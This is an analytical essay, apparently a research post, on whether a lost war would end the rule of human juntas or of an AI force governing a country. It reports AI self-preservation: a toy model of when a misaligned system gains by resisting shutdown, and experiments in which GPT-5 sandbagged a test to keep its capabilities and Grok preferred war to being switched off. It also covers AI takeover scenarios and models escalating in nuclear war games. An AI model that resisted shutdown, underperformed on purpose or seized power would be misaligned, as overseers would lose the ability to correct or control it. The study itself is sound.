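Treisman also cites a count by Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder of 38 cases in which a war came before democratization. The historical evidence suggested that the war had caused the reforms in only 5 of them, and was doubtful in another 12. Even if all the doubtful cases counted, war would have caused fewer than half of the 38 transitions. In Treisman's own results, between 23 and 45 percent of democratizations happened at a time of war, civil war or serious threat, but fewer than 5 percent involved rulers granting political rights to persuade citizens to fight or to disarm. A war and a transition that happen close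 together may have little to do with each other, so each case needs evidence of how one led to the other.

Victors sometimes push a defeated country toward democracy. After the First World War, France insisted on a democratic government in Hungary, and Japan became a democracy under American occupation after the Second. In 1871 Otto von Bismarck, who was no democrat, wanted an elected French assembly because he doubted that a peace treaty with unelected leaders would last. In these cases the pressure came from the victor, so they do not show that a defeated army turns against its rulers.

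### Does military rule help to cause defeat?

Officers who run ministries and watch one another for signs of a coup have less time to prepare for war. Greece's purges and Pakistan's years of martial law had probably weakened both armies before they faced an enemy. If military rule makes defeat more likely, that effect will account for some of the link between military government and defeat.

Caitlin Talmadge's work on Iraq is good evidence that political control of an army affects how it fights, because it compares the same army under tighter and looser control. For much of the war with Iran in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty and restricted training and communication between units. As the Iranian threat grew, he relaxed these controls, and parts of the army fought much better. Iraq was not under military rule, but juntas that fear a coup use many of the same methods.

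Some statistical evidence also suggests that military rule leads to civil war. Hanne Fjelde, whose work Geddes and colleagues review, found that civil wars become more likely the longer the military stays in power. This suggests that officers were not merely seizing power in countries already heading toward civil war, since the risk should then have been highest at the start. But when Matthew Wilson repeated the analysis using the broadest definition of military rule, the results changed substantially. Fjelde also studied how wars begin, so her findings don't show whether military governments are more likely to lose them.

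A junta that brings a defeat on itself may still fall because of it, so none of this by itself shows that defeat has no effect. The comparison between winners and losers misleads only if some third condition makes a government both more likely to lose and more likely to fall. Sudduth raises this problem. A ruler who appoints incompetent loyalists will have a weaker army, and those loyalists may also be worse at detecting a plot among the captains.

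Governments that lose wars can fall more often than others even if defeat has no effect, because fragile governments may be more likely both to lose and to fall. Suppose that 100 governments each fight a war, and that half are fragile and half are solid. Fragile governments lose 60 percent of their wars and solid ones lose 20 percent. Whatever happens in the war, 40 percent of the fragile governments and 10 percent of the solid ones fall within two years. Of the 40 governments that lose, 30 are fragile, and 13 of the 40 fall (33 percent). Of the 60 that do not lose, 20 are fragile, and 12 of the 60 fall (20 percent).

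The country factor in Chiozza and Goemans's model removes some of this bias because it accounts for countries where leaders always fall easily. But it does not account for weakness that develops shortly before a war. Argentina's banking crisis and recession had made Galtieri's government much more fragile in early 1982 than Videla's had been a few years earlier, yet the model gives both governments the same country factor.

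A result from medical statistics shows roughly how strong such a hidden weakness would have to be. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used it in 1959 to argue that no unknown trait of smokers could plausibly account for all of their extra lung cancer. In Chiozza and Goemans's raw figures, 49 percent of rulers who lost a war and 11 percent of those who won or drew were out of office after a year, a ratio of about 4.5. To explain the whole gap, fragility would have to make a ruler at least 4.5 times as likely to fall, and be at least 4.5 times as common among the losers as among the others. Even if every loser had been fragile before the war, no more than 22 percent of the others could have been.

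That is hard to believe of wars between states, where the enemy's size and wealth matter so much. Fragility probably explains part of the gap, and removals by foreign armies may explain some more, but defeat itself very likely harms the leaders who suffer it. The argument is much weaker for juntas alone. Croco and Weeks's raw contrast between vulnerable and secure dictators is a ratio of only 2.5, which chance could have produced even without a hidden weakness.

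## Whether the same causes would act on an AI force in power

Historically, most rulers who fell after a military defeat lost office because other people turned on them, such as generals who withdrew their support or captains who drove tanks into the capital. An AI force would have few or no people in such positions, so whether a lost war would endanger its hold on power depends on what replaces them.

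### Human rulers and AI rulers

Human rulers might depend on an AI force to stay in office, or AI systems might hold power themselves, with no person able to overrule them. Nearly all the published work concerns human rulers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, observes that even dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator with an automated army and police force, designed to be completely obedient, would no longer have this problem. He could be as much to blame for a lost war as Galtieri was, but much less likely to be overthrown for it.

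A second argument, gradual disempowerment, comes closer to describing AI rule. Kulveit and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025, argue that institutions have served people because they needed people's work, so people will lose influence as machines take over that work, even if no AI system sets out to take power. They discuss armed conflict only briefly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the argument critically and, according to Jedlička, they assume that security forces strengthened by AI would hold off any revolution.

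*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the same argument, argues that such a process probably would not leave AI systems in charge. If the systems do what their controllers intend, the officials and executives who formally control them should keep their power, leaving a small group of very powerful humans. AI systems are therefore more likely to end up ruling if they are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend.

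Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats AI systems as a political and military party in their own right. Goldstein considers a single system acting alone, a swarm of identical systems and a government of different ones, and expects these differences to matter less than the strategic situation the two sides face. That may be reasonable for explaining why a war starts, but the differences are essential to explaining why a government falls after losing one, because they determine whether anyone inside it can remove the leader.

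Conclusions about equipment and supply from work on human rulers also apply to AI rulers, because a drone needs electricity whoever commands it. Conclusions about loyalty do not apply, because they assume the machines are loyal to a person at the top.

### Do the rulers still need people?

Defeat damages a government's legitimacy, but this matters only if the rulers need people to cooperate. If machines did the work, collected the taxes and patrolled the streets, a government could lose nearly everyone's respect and still function. A general strike like Argentina's in December 1982 would disrupt very little.

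Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. New machinery has often provoked organized resistance. The Luddites attacked textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a political bloc to defend it. A government that relied on AI might therefore still have human supporters, and could lose them after a defeat.

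*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens. But these citizens may have little power over the government, because they cannot threaten to withdraw work that nobody needs. Jedlička also accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government suppressed them with soldiers and hangings.

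The legitimacy argument therefore depends on whether power stations, repair shops and chip factories still need human staff. If they do, a few thousand engineers who turned against the government after a defeat could do more damage than a hostile crowd of a million. War damage would probably increase the need for such people, at least until the force had rebuilt what it lost.

Legitimacy could also matter inside the force. A human ruler might have AI systems that follow whoever is the lawful head of state. If a defeat led to a dispute over who lawfully held the office, the systems would have to choose between the claimants. The ruler could avoid this by naming one man in their instructions, but then nobody would have authority over them if that man died or resigned.

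### Identical copies and rival systems

Officers in a junta decide whether to stay in power partly by guessing what their colleagues will do. Copies of one AI model would have little need to guess, because with the same information and instructions they would tend to reach the same decision. They also have no careers to protect and no loyalty to the navy over the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could keep the loyalty of its AI workforce from changing over time by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing the workforce with fresh copies.

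A real force might be much less uniform. It could buy models from several suppliers and give its air defences different instructions from its supply system. Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems may disagree about who is winning a war because they analyse information differently. Two AI systems with different training could disagree in the same way. After a defeat, one might calculate that the war was lost and the other might calculate that it should continue. Even copies of a single model could come to differ if they learned from experience, because only the copies at the front would have learned from the defeat.

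Disagreement threatens the leadership only if the systems that disagree control their own weapons and can refuse central orders. The factions in the Greek army mattered because each commanded troops. A defeat is unlikely to split a force whose central controller can overrule or switch off every other system.

Predictions differ sharply on whether an AI force would be loyal to a human ruler. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that "machine loyalty" will be no loyalty at all in human terms, since AI systems will develop unpredictably and nobody can punish them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI forces to be loyal, but only if developers can make them follow the ruler's commands. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can solve that technical problem.

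Identical copies would also tend to stay loyal or stop obeying together. Siad Barre survived the Somali officers' revolt of 1978 because other troops put it down. A ruler whose whole army ran on one model might face fewer revolts, but if one happened, he would have no loyal units left to stop it.

### Replacing a model that failed

After a defeat, a human ruler could blame the AI force, cancel the supplier's contract and install a different model. This might be safer than dismissing a general, who may have allies in the officer corps. Blaming the AI would be less convincing if the ruler had ordered the war himself. His colleagues might then want to remove him, and their success would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

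If AI systems held power, it would be hard to find anyone able to replace them after a defeat. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why the owner of a misaligned system would want to switch it off or reprogram it. A system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. An owner would have a similar reason to replace an AI commander that had just lost a war, but AI systems that hold power no longer answer to an owner.

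The force could replace its commanding copy with another copy of the same model, but the new commander would have the same judgment that lost the war. To change the leadership, humans or another AI system must be able to install a different model. If another AI system in the ruling group does this and keeps the group's rules, it counts as leader removal. If humans do it and take back control of the government, the regime has collapsed, even if every drone stays in service.

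Fear of blame can also restrain a leader before a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI system with penalties would do little to deter it if it already expected people to switch it off. Such a system would have less to lose from a defeat than an officer who expected a pension.

### Machines that do not refuse

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd because they feel they belong to it. Machines do not have that feeling, although they might refuse an order for other reasons, such as a rule they were trained to follow. Human rulers with an AI force would therefore have less reason to fear that a crackdown would cause a mutiny.

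Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect competition to push armies in this direction, because AI systems are faster than human operators and may be cheaper. They warn that this would remove a safeguard. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded procedure and correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov acted because he distrusted the equipment, not out of sympathy for Americans, so a machine without sympathy could in principle have done the same, provided it could treat its own sensor readings as unreliable.

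An AI force also has weaknesses that a human army lacks. Infantry cut off from headquarters can keep fighting for a while, but machines stop when their power runs out. Myanmar's junta replaced lost soldiers with conscripts, whereas an AI force would need new processors, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

An enemy may also be able to take over an AI force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that cyberattacks, unlike other forms of warfare, can give the attacker control of a country's military power rather than just disable it. Most soldiers who desert a beaten army go home, but captured machines could start fighting for the other side.

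Whether the coercion argument applies therefore depends on what the force still has after the war. If it lost machines abroad but kept its computers, power supply and communications at home, it could suppress a revolt much as Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard did in 1991, probably with fewer defections. If it lost because an enemy had broken into its command system, it might not be able to control its own capital.

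### An AI force has no barracks

Officers who give up power after a defeat can usually return to an army that the country still needs. When human rulers leave, the next government could likewise keep their AI force. But if AI systems had ruled the country, their successors would probably shut them down or retrain them to pursue different goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned system has strong reasons to resist both, because either would stop it from achieving its current goals.

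*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best policy for a misaligned system almost always includes confronting humans at some point to remove the risk of shutdown. The system benefits from confrontation only if its discount factor, *γ*, is above a certain threshold. The discount factor is the weight the system gives to the next period compared with the current one.

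A simpler model with invented numbers shows how a defeat could change that threshold. Suppose a system gains 1 point for every year it can pursue its goal. If it accepts human control, it faces a probability *s* of permanent shutdown after each year. If it resists, it has a 50 percent chance of running forever and a 50 percent chance of immediate shutdown. The expected values are:

- accepting control: 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *s*))
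- resisting: 0.5 / (1 − *γ*)

When *s* is 20 percent, resisting is better only if *γ* is above about 0.83. If a defeat makes people so hostile that *s* rises to 80 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.56, so a system that would have accepted human control before the war might fight on. A strongman who expects prison after a settlement faces much the same choice.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an AI system need not try to preserve itself. Staying in operation helps with many goals, but a system may also have goals that conflict with staying in operation, such as respect for what people want. Whether it resists shutdown depends on all its goals and how much weight each has.

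Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which says that, under certain assumptions, a system that prefers the results of staying on will try to prevent people from pressing its off-switch. One assumption is that the system's preferences depend only on the results, not on whether it has interfered with the switch. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption, and gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when its owner asks. An AI system might similarly prefer to go on governing unless the right people told it to stop.

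Thorstad's reply shows that resistance is not inevitable, but how far it applies depends on how the AI systems came to govern. If people had given them power under rules for taking it back, the systems might well follow those rules after a defeat. Systems that already governed against people's wishes would be unlikely to leave out of respect for those wishes.

Humans could try to make leaving power safer for the AI systems by promising not to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this promise would be credible, since people could later break it. A court also couldn't enforce an agreement that neither side would destroy the other, because the destroyed side could no longer sue. Argentina's officers faced a milder form of this problem when Congress annulled the amnesty they had given themselves.

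A further difficulty, according to Goldstein, is that agreeing to an off-switch changes the balance of power. Suppose an AI force has a 30 percent chance of winning if it fights on, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources. Fighting is then worth 24 percent of the original resources to the AI force (0.3 × 0.8) and 56 percent to the humans (0.7 × 0.8). Both would do better with a settlement that gave the AI force 30 percent and the humans 70. But if the settlement includes a working off-switch, the AI force can no longer resist, and the humans can take back its 30 percent whenever they like. If it foresees this, it may reject a deal that would leave both sides better off.

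Human armies also have familiar ways to stop fighting. A soldier who surrenders becomes a prisoner of war, and an island or a river can mark where an advance should end. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, which would make it harder for the two sides to agree on limits. Nobody has yet worked out how to treat an AI model that surrenders.

An AI force might have substitutes for the barracks that soldiers can return to after giving up power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of restoring a digital being, with its memories intact, from stored weights, the numbers that define a trained model. If the system trusted people to restore it, shutdown might then resemble a long imprisonment more than an execution. The paper also suggests that AI could help rival parties make binding agreements that each could verify.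 That suggestion concerns treaties between states, but the same technology might make a promise to a defeated AI government more believable.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Regular trade would then be worth more to both sides than conflict. People would have something to lose by destroying the AI systems, which is the nearest equivalent to civilians' reasons for keeping a defeated army. The offer would probably work better before a war than after one, when the public might not want to trade with systems that had just ruled it badly.

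A dangerous foreign enemy may have helped protect the Greek army in 1974, but it would probably protect an AI force less. Civilians who needed an army at once had to keep most of its officers. With an AI force, they could keep the machines and replace the model that had run both them and the government, provided they had another model ready.

### One flaw in every unit

Copies of one model may be less likely than officers to split after a defeat, but they may also be easier to defeat. Suppose a force has ten units and an enemy tactic has a 10 percent chance of working against each. If the units' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that the tactic defeats at least five of them is about 1 in 600. If all ten run the same model and have exactly the same weakness, the tactic has a 1 in 10 chance of defeating all of them and otherwise defeats none. The average loss is one unit in both cases, but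 the force with the shared weakness would lose units less often and be far more likely to lose all of them at once.

Fujimoto and Benz warn against depending solely on one AI system for work that needs a diverse set of experts, such as watching for disease outbreaks. They also note that some AI failures are hard to explain or reliably repair. An AI force might therefore know that it had lost without knowing how to avoid losing the same way again.

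Human armies can have shared weaknesses too. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967 because Egypt had left its aircraft exposed at many bases. An AI force might recover from such a mistake faster, since a correction could reach every unit within hours, whereas a human army has to retrain thousands of people. A shared flaw is most dangerous if the enemy can use it against the whole force before anyone finds a correction.

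Running several different models would reduce the danger but not remove it. Fujimoto and Benz warn that failures can cascade when many models work together. Different models would also be more likely to disagree, so rulers who feared a split would have a reason to prefer a single model, even though it would be easier to defeat. Rulers who kept restoring the same loyal snapshot would face a similar trade-off, because they would also restore its flaw, and retraining the model to remove the flaw might change its loyalty.

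### The same defeat under two governments

Two hypothetical countries each occupy a disputed province. Each time, a neighbouring state retakes the province within three weeks, destroys a fifth of the occupier's armed forces and stops at the old border. A junta of the army, navy and air force commanders rules one of the defeated countries. In the other, copies of a single AI model command all the forces, and no human can overrule them. The AI units lost because they all misread the same enemy decoys.

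In the first days after the defeat, the navy and air force accuse the army commander of dragging them into the war. His own generals also want to distance themselves from it, so they replace him. This removes the leader but leaves the junta in power. The AI force makes no such change, because its copies receive the same reports and reach the same conclusions, and no rival is available to take command.

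In the second week, crowds gather in both capitals. The junta's police clear the streets, but its commanders doubt that conscripts would fire if larger crowds returned. The AI force has no such doubts about its units, but engineers at the main power station and the largest computing centre walk out. If machines can run both sites, the strike has little effect. Otherwise, the AI force has to bargain with the engineers or compel them to work, and unwilling engineers can do a lot of damage.

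In the second month, the neighbouring state considers whether to attack again. The junta and the AI force each still have four-fifths of their units. The junta's officers have begun to change their tactics, but the AI force's units will all misread the same decoys until it retrains them. Delaying the retraining leaves the AI force open to conquest, but rushing it could affect the units' obedience in unexpected ways.

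In the sixth month, the services in the junta cannot agree on a president. They announce elections and ask for an amnesty, which they may or may not get. When the new government takes office, the regime has collapsed and the officers have returned to the barracks. In the country ruled by the AI force, citizens and the neighbouring state demand a working off-switch. If the AI force cares only about goals that need it to stay in operation, it will probably refuse and fight on, even with poor odds. If it gives more weight to people's wishes, it may accept at once, since it has no colleagues to persuade. Its rule could therefore last much longer than the junta's or end much sooner.

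A few changes to the example would make the AI force more like the junta. If its human founders had kept an off-switch, they could replace the failed model and blame it for the war, although the public might still hold them responsible for trusting it. If different models ran the army and the air force, one might decide the war was lost and refuse further orders. Rulers who feared this might limit communication between the two, as Saddam Hussein did with his army units in the 1980s, and the force would probably fight worse as a result.

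## What experiments with AI models add

No experiment has put AI systems in charge of a government, had them lose a war and then measured whether they kept power. The closest studies each test a single assumption about how an AI force would behave. They use general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, not military systems.

### Conceding and escalating

A ruler who is losing can accept terms or gamble on a recovery. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only its description. The side whose option had the higher value gained territory, and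 a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The most accommodating move they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The opponent lowered its own level of force after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level moves.

Escalation depended heavily on deadlines. In scenarios without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In scenarios with a fixed final turn, it won six of eight. The median value of its most escalatory move in each game rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons) to 900, which falls between threatening the enemy's cities and making final preparations to strike them. Near the end of one twelve-turn game, Claude was ahead by almost 4 points when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic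 nuclear attack and won.

This looks like gambling for resurrection, because a side that expects to lose at the deadline risks little by escalating. The evidence is modest, though. With so few games, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, and the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises from those without. *Shall we play a game*, King's College London's summary of the study, goes too far in claiming that losing models "escalated or died trying." When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, one side slowly lost ground for 40 turns without conceding, and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

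Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 twice chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents turned its choice into all-out war. Accidents could only raise the level of force. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a commentary on the study, questions Payne's design and interpretation of this rule.

### How much the rules explain

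Payne's rules gave a losing side almost no reason to concede. If its rival launched a full-scale conventional assault, valued at 80, returning to the start line (0) left a gap of 80 points. Proposing a ceasefire (−15) widened the gap to 95, so the losing side lost more ground. Surrender ended the game in defeat, with no credit for sparing the population or keeping the army.

The scenario descriptions favored the same result. One told the leaders that defeat would mean their imprisonment or execution, and another that the winner would take everything. Officers in a junta can often expect to return to their careers, so the study is better evidence about rulers who cannot safely leave power.

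A later game did reward models for giving in. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 newer models play 54 matches in which each side tried to destroy the other's base. A win earned 3 points and a defeat earned 0.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Times offered | Times accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Defeat, but with half a point | 59 | 3 |
| Peace | Draw, with 1 point for each side | 14 | 1 |
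| Ceasefire | No conventional attacks for three turns | 46 | 3 |

Many of these refusals may have been sensible. Leaving draws aside, a model did better on average by rejecting an ultimatum if its chance of winning was above one in six, and by rejecting peace if it was above one in three. The model also had no information about how much uranium its opponent had saved for a bomb, so a losing position might not have been apparent.

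In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium it needed to launch, but it had 24. GLM 5.2, which had only 11, believed the threat and accepted a draw. A model can therefore settle when it expects to lose and gains something by settling, although this is a single case. A government that has just lost a war would usually have better information about its position than these models had.

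In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, found that AI players' objectives could matter more than their weapons. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. But the analysts ran each version only a few times, and they cannot tell whether their results differed from Payne's because of the players' aims or because the players could choose their moves freely.

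Free choice of moves can also cause problems. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that when a language model also judges what each move achieves, its judgments can themselves drive escalation.

A known end point had a similarly strong effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of 320 games with four models. Every game that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds ended in war. Letting the models communicate made war less common.

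Training data is another possible cause. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and contains little on how to tolerate defeat. Models trained on it might therefore escalate readily even without instructions to win. In an early war-game study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found some escalation in all five models they tested, though those models are now long out of date.

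Panda and Reddie also object that games between models reveal little about how humans would fight. This objection matters less here, because the question is how the models themselves would behave. A more serious problem is that models may treat a game differently from a real decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented a nuclear launch as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a launch.

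These games only weakly support the assumption that a defeated AI force would fight on. They are stronger evidence that its response would depend on its aims and on what it could gain by settling. A real force would probably have a definite objective, so the version of League and Dawson's game with an explicit aim may be closest to a real case.

### Agreement between copies and between models

Copies of the same model can make different decisions from the same information. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

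Some of this variation came from the test, which shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers partly random. A real force could change that setting or follow the majority of its copies. The disagreements also differ from a quarrel between military services, because a copy that dissents once may agree the next time, while a naval officer has lasting reasons to side with the navy. The result weakens the assumption that copies always act alike, but does not make a lasting split much more likely.

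Different models disagree more consistently. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of models on escalation and found significantly different choices in 27 of the 28 pairs. The share of answers that favoured threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 percent. This supports the assumption that a force running several models could divide after a defeat.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer to questions of fact, and that this is more common among accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of this in confident errors by GPT and Claude models, but the evidence came from only 46 questions.

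Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between those of different families.

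If two models each accepted 20 percent of false claims and their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. This would rise to 8.2 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8 percent with a correlation of 0.36. Two copies that always gave the same answer would both accept 20 percent of false claims. In this example, replacing one copy with a different model removes about half of the shared errors, but choosing that model from another family removes few more. The study measured similar rates. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they did not. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

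Larger groups may also be less varied than they look. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models judging as a panel provide only about as much independent information as two votes.

This supports the assumption that one flaw could affect most of an AI force, and makes it less likely that buying models from several suppliers would prevent this. It is uncertain how much this matters in war, because judging written claims is very different from recognizing decoys. An enemy would also search for errors that the models share, and none of these tests included such a search.

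### Responsibility in teams of agents

Before a failed commander can be replaced, somebody has to notice the failure and act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

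The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two others, and no more than 5 with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A more capable model therefore did not reliably make a safer team.

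Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments, tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that difference remained after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

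| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers and had authority to change any part of the program. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious about their own parts of the program. The gain from the group chat could have been chance, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. On the news task, the link between diffusion of responsibility and the gap was weaker.

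The study gives some support to the assumption that an AI force without rival officers would be slow to correct a failing command. Its agents often left a problem alone because it was outside their assignment, whereas Greece's military chiefs refused an order outside their own services' narrow interests. But a force could give one agent authority over the whole campaign, and human rulers would then also have a specific agent to blame and replace.

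The comparison is limited because the experiment measured neglect rather than blame or revolt. The agents were cooperating on a job and had no commander to overthrow. The experiment also used only Claude models, and other models may divide responsibility differently.

### Staying in operation

An AI government would have a reason to resist shutdown or retraining only if it considered what would happen to its goals. The essay *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes change their behavior because of how it will affect later versions of the same model. Models sometimes describe these successors as future versions of themselves.

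Such behaviour makes self-continuation more plausible, but it is not evidence that a model would resist people who openly decided to replace it. The model might accept a successor with the same goals.

One test came closer to resistance. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a 2025 report by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly on a test to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Its deceptive behaviour depended heavily on its instructions, especially strong ones such as being told that it had only one goal. This fits Thorstad's view that resistance depends on a system's goals. It also suggests that people could cause resistance by ordering an AI force to pursue victory above everything else.

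Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, posed the choice to models more directly and reported that Grok would choose to drag its country into war over being switched off. This was an informal experiment on a personal blog, and another of its findings, on how Claude valued civilians of different nationalities, appeared in one Claude model but not in a larger one. The experiment is not enough to predict how Grok would act in general, let alone how a military system would.

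Another weakness of these tests is that models may realize they are being tested. OpenAI found that a model can correctly recognize a safety test and still misjudge which answer the test rewards. Whether a model resists or accepts replacement, it may therefore be doing what it thinks the testers want. After a real defeat, an AI government would have much stronger evidence that the threat of shutdown was genuine.

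### Losing control without a battle

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. This is evidence that an enemy could seize networked systems without a battle, and it supports the assumption that an AI force could lose control of its units even with little physical damage. But AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders, so taking over a well-guarded military network would probably be harder.
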